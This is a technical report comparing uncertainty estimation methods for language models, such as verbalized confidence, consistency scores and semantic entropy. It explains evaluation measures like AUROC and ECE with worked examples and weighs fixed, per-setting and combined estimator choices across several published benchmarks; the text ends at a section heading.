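# Combining uncertainty estimation methods or choosing one for each model and task

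## Confidence scores, the methods that produce them, and how they are judged

A language model answers almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation is research on telling the two apart without a reference answer. An estimator takes a question and a model's answer and returns a confidence score, a number that should be higher the more likely the answer is to be correct. Some estimators instead return an uncertainty score, which should be higher the more likely the answer is to be wrong.

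Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list 35 uncertainty estimators that use only a model's text output. They compared 24 of them and found that none was best in every case. So anyone who wants a confidence score has to use one estimator throughout, choose one for each model and task, or combine several. The right approach depends on what the estimators compute and what "best" means.

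### One question and what to do with the answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates an estimator with the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and five answers a model might give if asked five times: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington. Any current model should answer this question correctly, but using only five names keeps the arithmetic short.

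If the model answers "Jefferson," an application without an estimator passes the name on to the user. An estimator lets the application compare the answer's confidence score with a threshold and reply "I do not know" when the score is below it. This is the basic scheme in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Wang and Zhang mention that the application can also respond to a low score by checking the answer against an outside source, sending the question to a stronger model, or handing it to a human expert.

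### The estimator families

Estimators differ in the access they need. Black-box estimators need only the text the model writes, while white-box estimators need token probabilities or the model's internal activations. Many commercial providers expose neither.

The cheapest white-box score comes from the probabilities themselves. A language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token has a probability given the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer grows: two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, ten give 0.35. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore divide by length. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities pᵢ, the length-normalized score is

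score = (1/L) · Σ log pᵢ

Both the short and the long answer now score log 0.9. The score requires no computation beyond the model call that produced the answer. Its weakness is that token probabilities also depend on wording. For example, "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are the same answer, but the model splits probability between them.

Verbalized confidence comes from a prompt that asks the model to state how sure it is, instead of from token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested prompts that request the answer and a number together, and two-stage prompts that request the number in a second turn. The model can also reply in words. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), it picks an expression on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and the researchers map the expressions to equally spaced numbers between 0 and 1.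 Verbalized confidence takes one or two calls and requires only black-box access. *Just Ask for Calibration* found the stated numbers better calibrated than token probabilities on several closed models from 2023, with mixed results on the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat. Wang and Zhang worry that a stated confidence may reflect a style of talking that the model picked up in training rather than anything about the answer.

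Consistency scores rest on repetition instead. The application puts the same question to the model M times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how many samples agree with the answer it intends to return:

C = (number of samples that match the answer) / M

Jefferson appears in two of the five samples and gets 0.4, while Monroe would get 0.2. Exact matching breaks down when answers are full sentences, so many versions instead assign each pair of samples a similarity between 0 and 1. An auxiliary model, such as one trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, can compute this similarity. The degree-matrix score, one of the better-known variants, equals 1 minus the average similarity over all M² ordered pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. In the example, seven of the 25 pairs match (four among the two Jeffersons and one for each of the other names),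 so the uncertainty is 1 − 7/25 = 0.72. Drawing the samples takes M calls to the model. Wang and Zhang drew five samples per question, and Xia and colleagues drew twenty.

Semantic entropy also starts from samples but summarizes them differently. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it in three steps: sample several answers, cluster those that entail each other in both directions, and compute the entropy over the clusters. If cluster k has the share pₖ, then

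U = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The president example has clusters of sizes 2, 1, 1 and 1, which are shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.33. It would be 0 if all five answers were identical and 1.61 if all five were different. The original version calculates the cluster shares from token probabilities, which makes it white-box. A later version counts samples instead, so it needs only the text.

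Semantic entropy has two limits. It scores the question rather than a particular answer, so Jefferson and Monroe get the same 1.33. It also detects uncertainty only when the sampled answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to detect what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect generations and only a subset of hallucinations. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it in every sample gets an entropy of zero. Consistency scores miss this kind of error too.

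In self-evaluation, the model judges its own answer. In the P(True) procedure of Kadavath and colleagues, a second prompt shows the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability that the model assigns to option A. P(True) is white-box because it uses a token probability, whereas verbalized confidence is read from the model's written text. A variant first shows the model five of its own samples and then asks about one of them. This helped considerably on short-answer tasks but less on code and multi-step arithmetic. Where only text is available, an application can ask the model whether the answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain and map the reply to 1, 0 or 0.5, as BSDetector does for one of its two components.

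The last family of methods trains a classifier on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while generating text. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) includes one such method, SAPLMA, among its 19 estimators. Its classifier takes the activations at the last token of the answer as input and is trained on answers already marked right or wrong. After training, it can score an answer without generating more text. Kadavath and colleagues built a related method, P(IK), for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They fine-tuned the whole network along with the added output, rather than training a classifier on a frozen model, and used 30 sampled answers per question to obtain the labels.

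| Estimator family | Access | Model calls per question | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized token probability | White-box | 1 | None |
| Verbalized confidence | Black-box | 1, or 2 with a separate confidence prompt | None |
| Consistency of sampled answers | Black-box | M, plus 1 if the final answer comes from its own call | None |
| Semantic entropy | Black-box with counted clusters, white-box with token probabilities | As for consistency | None |
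| P(True) | White-box | 2, or M + 1 if the prompt shows M samples | None |
| Classifier on activations | White-box | 1 | Needed for training |

Counting calls to the language model is a more useful way to compare compute than the ratings in the literature. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, rate sampling methods as "high" in compute, whereas Wang and Zhang rate most of them "medium" because their list also contains methods in which several agents debate an answer. Xia and colleagues attribute most of the compute to the repeated calls to the language model, and the auxiliary models that compare samples add comparatively little.

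### Discrimination and calibration

Confidence scores are judged on discrimination and calibration. They discriminate well if correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones. They are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Neither property implies the other, and the common measures differ in which one they assess.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of incorrect answers accepted as the confidence threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

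Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It sorts answers by confidence into bins, usually ten, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Lower is better. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, while other work uses bins of equal width, so ECE values from different papers are not strictly comparable.

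The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better, and a method that assigns 0.5 to every answer scores 0.25.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) asks how much the remaining answers improve as the least confident ones drop out. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, lays out the computation. Sort the outputs by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain share, and record the average quality of the rest. Repeat for every share and take the area under the resulting curve. Then compare that area with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always removes the worst output first:

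PRR = (area for the estimator − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random rejection, and a negative value means that the estimator removes good outputs before bad ones. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores, but it also accepts graded quality, which is useful for translations and summaries because they are rarely just right or wrong. To compute AUROC for these tasks, researchers must first choose a quality level that counts as correct, and Vashurin and colleagues say this choice has been quite arbitrary.

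An estimator can do well on one measure and poorly on another. In an invented example with six answers, estimator A ranks the answers correctly but is overconfident, while estimator B ranks them poorly but gives reasonable confidence scores.

| Answer | Outcome | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.97 | 0.34 |
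| 4 | Incorrect | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 5 | Incorrect | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| 6 | Incorrect | 0.91 | 0.32 |

There are nine ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. A ranks all nine pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 1, while B ranks six in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.67.

With ECE bins of width 0.1, all of A's scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1. They average 0.955, but only half the answers are correct, so A's ECE is about 0.46. B's scores fall into two bins. The upper one averages 0.66, and two of its three answers are correct. The lower one averages 0.34, and one of its three answers is correct. B's ECE is therefore below 0.01. The Brier scores are 0.43 for A and 0.22 for B. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 would result in a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than A's.

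A has a PRR of 1. As B's answers are rejected one by one, the share of remaining answers that are correct is 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1, an average of 0.63. The oracle averages 0.81 and random rejection 0.50, so B's PRR is about 0.41. Malinin and Gales describe a version in which a human or other oracle corrects the rejected outputs, and the corrected outputs stay in the average. That version gives B 0.33 from the same six scores. When answers are either right or wrong, it always equals 2 × AUROC − 1. PRR values, too, are comparable only when they are calculated the same way.

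Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, and a human check costs 1 and always catches the error. A check is then worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%, which means confidence is below 0.9. Under this rule, the application checks nothing with A, and the three wrong answers cost 30. With B it checks all six answers, which costs 6. A does much worse despite its perfect ranking because the rule treats its scores as probabilities of being correct, and they are too high.

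But A's fault is easier to fix. With labelled answers from the same source, a user can learn a mapping from A's raw scores to observed accuracy, and a threshold around 0.96 then sends exactly the three wrong answers to a person, at a cost of 3. A mapping that preserves order cannot do the same for B, because answer 4 will always rank above answer 2. Vashurin and colleagues propose an order-preserving mapping based on isotonic regression. They also tried averaging within bins, but warn that it can change the order of the scores and so make the ranking worse. Many estimators need such a mapping anyway, because their scores are not probabilities. An entropy of 1.33, for example, must be converted into a probability before ECE or the Brier score is meaningful.

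The experiments of Kadavath and colleagues show the same split. Adding more worked examples to the P(True) prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. P(IK) trained only on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194 on arithmetic. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC to 0.987 and cut the Brier score to 0.042. The trivia-trained version evidently ranked the arithmetic questions nearly correctly already, and much of its error came from scores that were too high or too low overall.

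For a user with labelled data, discrimination is the more important property when choosing a method, because the scores can be calibrated afterwards. Without labels, the user has to rely on the raw scores, so calibration matters much more. If the application just needs to reject the least confident tenth of its outputs, whatever their scores, only the ranking matters.

### Four ways to use the estimators

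Call one model paired with one dataset or task a setting. A user who faces several settings has four options.

The simplest approach is to use one estimator everywhere, and the natural choice is the best fixed estimator, meaning the one with the highest average result across settings. This approach runs only one method per question and needs no labelled answers from a new setting, at least for ranking. But it fails in any setting where that estimator fails.

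Per-setting selection means testing the candidate estimators on labelled answers for each combination of model and task, then keeping the best one. Only that estimator runs in operation, which keeps computation per question low, but users must repeat the testing whenever the model or task changes. They may also choose the wrong estimator if the labelled sample is small. Researchers can compute the upper limit on this method's performance by using the test results to choose the best estimator in each setting. Users can't make this "oracle" choice in practice because they don't have those results in advance.

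A combination runs several estimators on every question and merges their scores into one. A fixed combination uses weights set in advance, as in a plain average. A trained combination uses a small classifier that learns the weights from labelled answers. Both need enough compute to run every estimator, though estimators can share samples. For example, consistency and semantic entropy can both use the same five answers. The scores also come on different scales (log probabilities, entropies, percentages), so they have to be converted to a common scale before they are merged.

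Per-query selection chooses which estimator to run or trust for each incoming question. An application might use one method for questions with short factual answers and another for arithmetic. This is in principle the most flexible form of selection, but also the most demanding, because the system must predict from a single question which estimator will do well on it.

In a hypothetical example with two settings, estimator X has an AUROC of 0.82 in the first and 0.60 in the second, while estimator Y has 0.66 and 0.74. X is the best fixed estimator, with an average of 0.71 against 0.70 for Y. The oracle choice uses X in the first setting and Y in the second and averages 0.78, the highest average possible when choosing one estimator per setting. A combination can exceed 0.78 because it uses both scores on every question, and one may correct the other's mistakes within a setting. It can also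 fall below 0.71 if the weaker score mostly adds noise.

All four options concern several scores for the answer of one model. Combining several models is different, although the word "ensemble" is used for both. Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models that differed only in their random seeds, averaged their predictions, and measured the models' disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. That procedure changes the output as well as the score, and it multiplies the compute needed to train and run the system. Bakman and colleagues use "ensembling" to mean merging several scores for one query, which leaves the answer unchanged.

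The border is not perfectly sharp. Wang and Zhang describe work in which a second model answers the same question and its agreement with the first is used as a confidence signal, which is useful even when the second model is weaker. A combination can include this signal like any other score if the user is willing to run another model.

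## Benchmark comparisons across models and tasks

The gain from choosing an estimator for each setting depends on how often the best estimator changes and how much it outperforms the others. Wang and Zhang provide the best data on both because they published results for each setting.

### Twenty-four black-box estimators

Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, all from 2025, on questions from four datasets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, HotpotQA requires connecting several facts, CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, and TruthfulQA is about popular misconceptions. The models answer freely on the first three and pick an option on TruthfulQA. Pairing each model with each dataset gives 12 open-ended settings and four multiple-choice ones.

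For each dataset, the researchers used 50 questions for tuning, such as mapping raw scores to confidences, and 500 others for evaluation. The models generally reasoned step by step before answering. For the open-ended datasets, GPT-5.1 compared each answer with a reference and marked it correct or incorrect.

Four of the 24 estimators are forms of verbalized confidence. In the simplest, the model reasons, answers and states its confidence as a number. In TopK, the model gives several candidate answers (two in these tests), each with its own number. In VPD (verbalized probability distribution), the model gives candidates whose probabilities sum to 1, including "none of the above". A VPD reply to the president question might be Jefferson 0.6, Adams 0.2, Monroe 0.1 and none of the above 0.1. In the fourth form, the model expresses its confidence in hedging words, which a fixed list maps to numbers.

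Wang and Zhang ran each form once per question and also with five samples. In the sampled version, they averaged the confidence over answers with the same meaning and returned the answer with the highest average. Average AUROC over the 12 open-ended settings was:

| Verbalized confidence | One call | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| TopK | 0.746 | 0.820 |
| VPD | 0.771 | 0.825 |
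| Hedging words | 0.698 | 0.790 |

Sampling helps every form, especially the weaker ones. Wang and Zhang suggest that VPD does well because the model has to compare alternatives instead of rating a single answer. Accuracy is about 69% to 70% for all four forms, so the differences in AUROC come mostly from the confidence scores.

Another 11 estimators measure how far sampled answers agree. The best of them on average is SelfCheckGPT, at 0.783. It takes the answer that the application intends to return, splits it into sentences, and asks an auxiliary entailment model how likely each sampled answer is to contradict each sentence. For a sentence o and samples y₁ to y_M, the uncertainty is

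U(o) = (1/M) · Σ P(yᵢ contradicts o)

In the president example, three of the five samples contradict "Jefferson", so the uncertainty is about 0.6 if the entailment model classifies each pair with high confidence.

The degree-matrix score comes within 0.001 of SelfCheckGPT on average. Kernel language entropy and SNNE, which also use entailment models, are about as close. SNNE is a smoothed variant of semantic entropy that doesn't cluster answers. Methods that compare sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) do somewhat worse, at 0.765 and 0.771. Wang and Zhang think this is because two answers can be close in embedding space and still disagree on a date or a name. Semantic entropy averages only 0.761. With five samples it can take only seven values, so it produces many ties, which put it at a disadvantage on a ranking measure.

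SPUQ, a method that rewords the question, averages 0.776. It collects an answer to each rewording and measures how similar these answers are to the original one, giving more weight to rewordings that stay close to the original question:

C = Σ s(y₀, yᵢ) · s(x₀, xᵢ) / Σ s(x₀, xᵢ)

Here x₀ and y₀ are the original question and answer, xᵢ and yᵢ are a rewording and its answer, and s is a similarity. Suppose four rewordings are equally close to the original question. If two produce the original answer and the other two produce answers with a similarity of 0.2 to it, the confidence is (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6.

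Single-call VPD scores 0.771, and SelfCheckGPT scores 0.783 with six model calls (five samples and the answer itself), so someone with limited compute loses little by asking one well-designed question. AUROC for the sampling-based estimators generally rises with the number of samples. Wang and Zhang found no such steady gain for verbalized confidence when they varied the number of samples on Qwen3-4B.

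More elaborate procedures don't reliably help. Collab, in which five agents with assigned roles propose answers and five others deliberate over them, averages 0.787. ArgLLMs, which builds a tree of arguments for and against an answer, scores 0.721. COTA, which compares the steps of sampled reasoning chains, scores 0.698, possibly because valid chains can reach the same answer through different steps. Wang and Zhang suspect that deliberation sometimes leads a correct minority of agents to switch to the majority's wrong answer.

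The table shows the methods that Wang and Zhang name as best when they average the open-ended results by dataset or by model. SteerConf and DiNCo are hybrid methods, which merge several signals. "Sampled" means five samples.

| Results averaged for | Best discrimination | Best calibration |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Sampled VPD | Sampled VPD |
| HotpotQA | SteerConf | Sampled VPD |
| CoQA | DiNCo | Sampled TopK |
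| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B | SteerConf | Sampled VPD |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sampled VPD | SteerConf |
| GPT-5-mini | Sampled TopK | Plain number, one call |

The paper appears to list the wrong method as the best calibrated on CoQA. It lists sampled TopK, but in its detailed results that method has an average ECE of 0.095, while the single-call version has a lower error of 0.058.

The ranking changes again on TruthfulQA. T3, which prompts the model to argue for each option in turn and then rate the options with all the arguments in view, has the best average AUROC at 0.858. UF, a hybrid designed for multiple choice, follows at 0.856, then sampled TopK at 0.848 and sampled VPD at 0.844. Sampled VPD has the lowest ECE. Semantic entropy falls to 0.692 and COTA to 0.502, which is chance level.

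With DeepSeek-V3.2, T3 changes the answers as well as the scores. The model gets 66% of the questions right under T3 and 78% when it answers normally. For most applications, T3's better ranking of answers doesn't make up for this loss of accuracy.

Some estimators can't be used for both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. T3 and UF need a list of options, and Wang and Zhang ran only one of the 11 sampling-based estimators, semantic entropy, on multiple choice. Among the estimators that work in both formats, sampled VPD has the highest average AUROC over all 16 settings, at 0.830 (calculated from the published results). SteerConf leads on open-ended questions with 0.826 but drops to 0.765 on TruthfulQA. Sampled VPD is therefore the natural candidate in this benchmark for a user who wants one black-box estimator for both formats.

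### What per-setting selection is worth

The 11 sampling-based estimators allow a clean calculation of the cost of not selecting, because they all score the same answers. The estimator with the highest AUROC in each of the 12 open-ended settings is:

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SelfCheckGPT, 0.838 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.798 | Degree matrix, 0.778 |
| Qwen3-30B | SPUQ, 0.845 | SNNE, 0.812 | Eccentricity, 0.750 |
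| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Inverse-entropy, 0.782 | Degree matrix, 0.827 | SelfCheckGPT, 0.825 |
| GPT-5-mini | SPUQ, 0.786 | SPUQ, 0.807 | Embedding similarity, 0.763 |

Seven estimators each rank first in at least one comparison. Eccentricity, like the degree matrix, treats the sampled answers as a graph and measures how widely they spread. Inverse-entropy rewords the question, as SPUQ does, and compares the relationships among the rewordings with those among their answers.

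Seven different estimators come first in at least one of the 12 settings, but many of the wins are tiny. In four settings, the winner leads the runner-up by less than 0.001 AUROC. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V3.2, the degree matrix beats SNNE by 0.0001. The number of winners doesn't show how much AUROC a user would lose by using the best fixed estimator in every setting, which is what matters to the user.

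Wang and Zhang don't report this loss, but it can be computed from their published AUROC values. The averages below were calculated for this report.

| Way of choosing among the 11 estimators | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 0.773 |
| Use SelfCheckGPT everywhere (best fixed estimator) | 0.783 |
| Use the best estimator for each dataset | 0.790 |
| Use the best estimator for each model | 0.790 |
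| Use the best estimator in each setting (oracle choice) | 0.801 |

The oracle choice beats the best fixed estimator by 0.018. The true benefit of selecting within this group is smaller, because the oracle picks estimators by their scores on the test questions, which partly reflect luck. Choosing by model alone, or by dataset alone, achieves about 0.007 of the 0.018.

The loss from always using SelfCheckGPT also varies widely across settings. SelfCheckGPT is the best estimator in three settings and trails by at most 0.027 in seven more. But on TriviaQA it trails by 0.060 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.061 with GPT-5-mini, and these two settings account for more than half of the total loss. The best estimator in both is one that rewords the question. However, two estimators of this kind, SPUQ and inverse-entropy, are the worst of the 11 on CoQA with Qwen3-4B. Testing is therefore mainly useful for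 finding the few settings where SelfCheckGPT falls well behind the best estimator.

Which estimators are in the pool matters more than how the user selects among them. Sampled VPD averages 0.825 when used in all 12 settings, higher than the oracle choice among all 11 sampling-based estimators, and it beats the best of the 11 in eight settings. It takes five calls, no more than the others. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since sampled VPD also chooses which answer to return, but its accuracy is within a point of that of the answers the other 11 score.

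Choosing among the verbalized methods still helps somewhat. An oracle choice among the four forms, each with one call or five samples, averages 0.841, which is 0.016 higher than sampled VPD. Adding the 11 sampling-based estimators raises the oracle average by less than 0.001, and one of them ranks first in only one setting, CoQA with DeepSeek-V3.2.

VPD is weaker on CoQA with GPT-5-mini, where the sampled version has an AUROC of 0.727 and the single-call version 0.803. Neither value is very precise, because GPT-5-mini answers about 94% of these questions correctly, which leaves only roughly 28 wrong answers. Still, the result is a reason to test even the best fixed estimator on a particular task before relying on it there.

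### The dispute over hedging words

Wang and Zhang found that hedging words ranked last among the four verbalized forms. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models, far more than Wang and Zhang did, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models and including versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi. All of the models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with about 12,000 questions across academic subjects.

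Tao and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, asking the model for a short analysis, an answer with suitable hedging, and a confidence from 0 to 100. They computed three scores from each reply: the stated number, the length-normalized token probability where the provider exposed it, and a score for the hedging. To score the hedging, they removed the stated number and had a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, read the rest and return a confidence between 0 and 1. Averaged over all models, the hedging score was roughly 10% better than the second-best method on both AUROC and ECE.

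The average hides a clear pattern, which appears in the AUROC values for individual models:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Token probability | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.263 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.610 | 0.638 | 0.565 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.846 | 0.776 | not available | 0.741 |
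| Qwen3-14B, reasoning mode | 0.829 | 0.750 | 0.809 | 0.752 |

Hedging is the best of the three methods on average over these 80 models, but that average is a poor guide for someone using a strong model. Hedging wins by a wide margin on weak models, whose stated confidence numbers are close to useless, but its advantage shrinks or disappears on strong ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini rank their answers better with a stated number than with hedging. In reasoning mode, where the model writes out a long chain of thought first, seven of the eight Qwen3 models do better with either the stated number or token probabilities.

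Task format probably explains only a small part of the disagreement between Tao and colleagues, who used only multiple choice, and Wang and Zhang, whose settings are mostly open-ended. Hedging also comes last of the four forms on TruthfulQA, which is multiple choice, with and without sampling. With a single call, it trails the plain number by 0.012 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.023 on open-ended questions. This test of format is imperfect because TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro also differ in content.

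The choice of models explains more of the difference between the two studies. On TruthfulQA with Qwen3-4B, hedging is the best of the four single-call forms, at 0.786. Tao and colleagues also found it ahead for their version of Qwen3-4B, at 0.743 against 0.691 for the stated number. The two studies disagree on the larger Qwen3-30B, where hedging leads by 0.015 on MMLU-Pro but trails the plain number by 0.062 on TruthfulQA. The studies also compared hedging with different methods. Tao and colleagues did not include TopK and VPD, the strongest single-call forms in Wang and Zhang's results.

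The two studies probably differ most in how they score hedging. One uses a fixed list, which covers only expressions of certainty. The other uses Llama 4 Maverick as a judge and gives it the question and the whole reply, including the analysis, so its scores can depend on much more than words such as "probably". Tao and colleagues noticed one such effect. Small models often ignore the instructions, and the judge gives these replies low confidence. Many of these replies are also wrong, which raises the AUROC without any self-knowledge in the small model. Tao and colleagues discarded replies from which they could not extract an answer or a score, 17% on average, but this evidently didn't remove the effect.

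The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also give wrong answers lower scores because they are wrong, even though its prompt tells it to judge only the certainty expressed. It answers 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly itself, so it could recognize many of the errors. Tao and colleagues checked the judge with sentences such as one in which someone believes it is "highly likely" that their boss owns a blue car, and it ranked the hedging expressions in a sensible order. But nobody could know whether those statements were true, so the check doesn't show whether an answer's correctness affects the judge's scores on MMLU-Pro.

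Neither study scored the same replies with both a judge and a fixed list. Until a study does, it is safest to treat the two as different estimators. Converting phrases into numbers with a fixed list takes little computation but performs poorly. Having a second model judge the reply performs well, especially when the first model is weak. This requires an extra call to a capable model, although Tao and colleagues describe it as a single-pass method.

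### Model size and consistency scores

Tao and colleagues left repeated sampling out of their main comparison, but they did test it on the Qwen3 models without reasoning mode. They drew ten extra answers per question. The AUROC of the resulting consistency score rises with model size, while that of hedging falls:

| Model | Accuracy | Hedging words | Consistency of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
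| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.529 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.632 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

The best estimator changes at about 8 billion parameters. This is the clearest case in these benchmarks of the best estimator depending on the model, because the dataset, prompt and model family stay the same. Tao and colleagues call the improvement in AUROC from sampling relatively marginal, which is reasonable for the series as a whole but not for the 32B model, where the improvement is 0.112. A user who tests estimators on a small model to save money may therefore choose the wrong one for the large model.

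Tao and colleagues found that AUROC was on average more than 10% higher for questions in mathematics, biology, health and physics than for questions in law, philosophy, history and psychology. They saw the same pattern for all three of their main scores. If the subject affects all the scores similarly, it changes how much a user can trust any of them but gives little reason to switch between them. Compressing the models to lower numerical precision usually changed results by less than 5%.

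### Long scientific answers and the trouble with ECE

The benchmarks so far mostly concern discrimination. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) concentrated on calibration in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. They collected 685,000 long-form responses from up to 20 open-weight models by OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen and Google, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions come from multiple-choice and arithmetic datasets and range from grade-school science to GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that are hard to look up. The responses are long because the models reason at length, but each ends in an answer that a program can check.

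Answer frequency, the simplest consistency score, produced the most reliable calibration. Verbalized confidence was systematically biased and correlated poorly with correctness. In Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 results, the consistency score also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than stated numbers, token probabilities or hedging at every model size. For Qwen3-32B, the ECE was 0.082 for consistency, 0.149 for token probabilities and 0.228 for the stated number.

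This seems to conflict with Wang and Zhang's results, in which sampled VPD has the lowest average ECE on open-ended questions (0.086). But their 24 estimators did not include plain answer frequency. Sampled VPD also uses repeated sampling, and a few samples that disagree are enough to lower its confidence. With a single call, verbalized confidence looks as bad as Müller and colleagues found it, with an average ECE of 0.235 for the plain number and 0.141 for VPD. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B, the plain number has an ECE of 0.643 because the model is right only about a quarter of the time, but its stated confidence is still near certainty.

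Müller and colleagues also examined the probabilities that models assign to the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. They found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, concentrates nearly all the probability on one letter, so that letter's probability is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Models trained further for reasoning show the same effect, although reasoning seems to weaken it in some providers' models.

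Tao and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models before and after this kind of training and concluded that it improves both calibration and discrimination for all three of their scores. Their detailed results support this for stated numbers but not for token probabilities. The ECE of token probabilities gets worse in all six models, for example from 0.324 to 0.418 for Qwen3-4B, but their AUROC improves in five of the six, for example from 0.558 to 0.733 for Qwen3-30B. Training made these probabilities more overconfident but better at ranking answers. A user with labelled answers can correct the overconfidence, so poor ECE alone is not a good reason to reject token probabilities.

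Reasoning mode lowers the ECE of Qwen3-14B's token probabilities from 0.292 to 0.090, but some of this improvement may come from accuracy, which rises from 63% to 83%. Higher accuracy reduces the ECE of an overconfident score even if the score stays the same. For example, a score that is always 1 has an ECE equal to the error rate.

For this reason ECE is a poor way to compare estimators across models, and Müller and colleagues warn against using it as the only measure. In Wang and Zhang's results, GPT-5-mini answers 95.6% of the CoQA questions correctly when it also states its confidence as a plain number. That number has an ECE of 0.010, the lowest for any verbalized form in any open-ended setting, but an AUROC of only 0.682. Giving every answer a score of 0.956 would produce an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Taking five samples raises the AUROC to 0.727 but worsens the ECE to 0.108,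 so selecting by ECE would favor the single call despite its lower AUROC.

### Translation, summaries and single claims

A comparison limited to question answering doesn't show which estimator to use for other kinds of text. The LM-Polygraph benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues includes white-box estimators and covers 11 tasks, including question answering, translation, summarization and checking individual claims in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Vashurin and colleagues note that scores based on token probabilities often perform about as well as methods that need far more computation.

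Density-based estimators, a white-box family in the benchmark, represent the input as a list of numbers and measure how far it lies from the model's training data, without evaluating the answer. They are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and need no extra model calls, but they require access to the training data, which users of commercial models rarely have.

Checking individual claims limits which estimators an application can use. Suppose it needs to flag false statements in a biography written by a model. Vashurin and colleagues argue that sampling-based estimators don't work here, because another sample of the biography may not mention the same claim. The application can easily use token probabilities instead, by multiplying the probabilities of only the tokens that make up the claim. It can also use P(True), by asking the model about each claim separately.

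The benchmark also includes claim-conditioned probability, a method designed for single claims. It replaces individual tokens with alternatives to which the model also gave some probability, and checks whether the meaning of the claim changes. If the model's probability was split between "was born in" and "came from", the uncertainty concerns wording and the method ignores it. Uncertainty between 1743 and 1745 counts because a different year changes the claim.

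An application that answers short questions and checks biographies may need two uncertainty estimators, even if one of them is the best fixed estimator on every question-answering benchmark.

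## Why benchmark rankings differ

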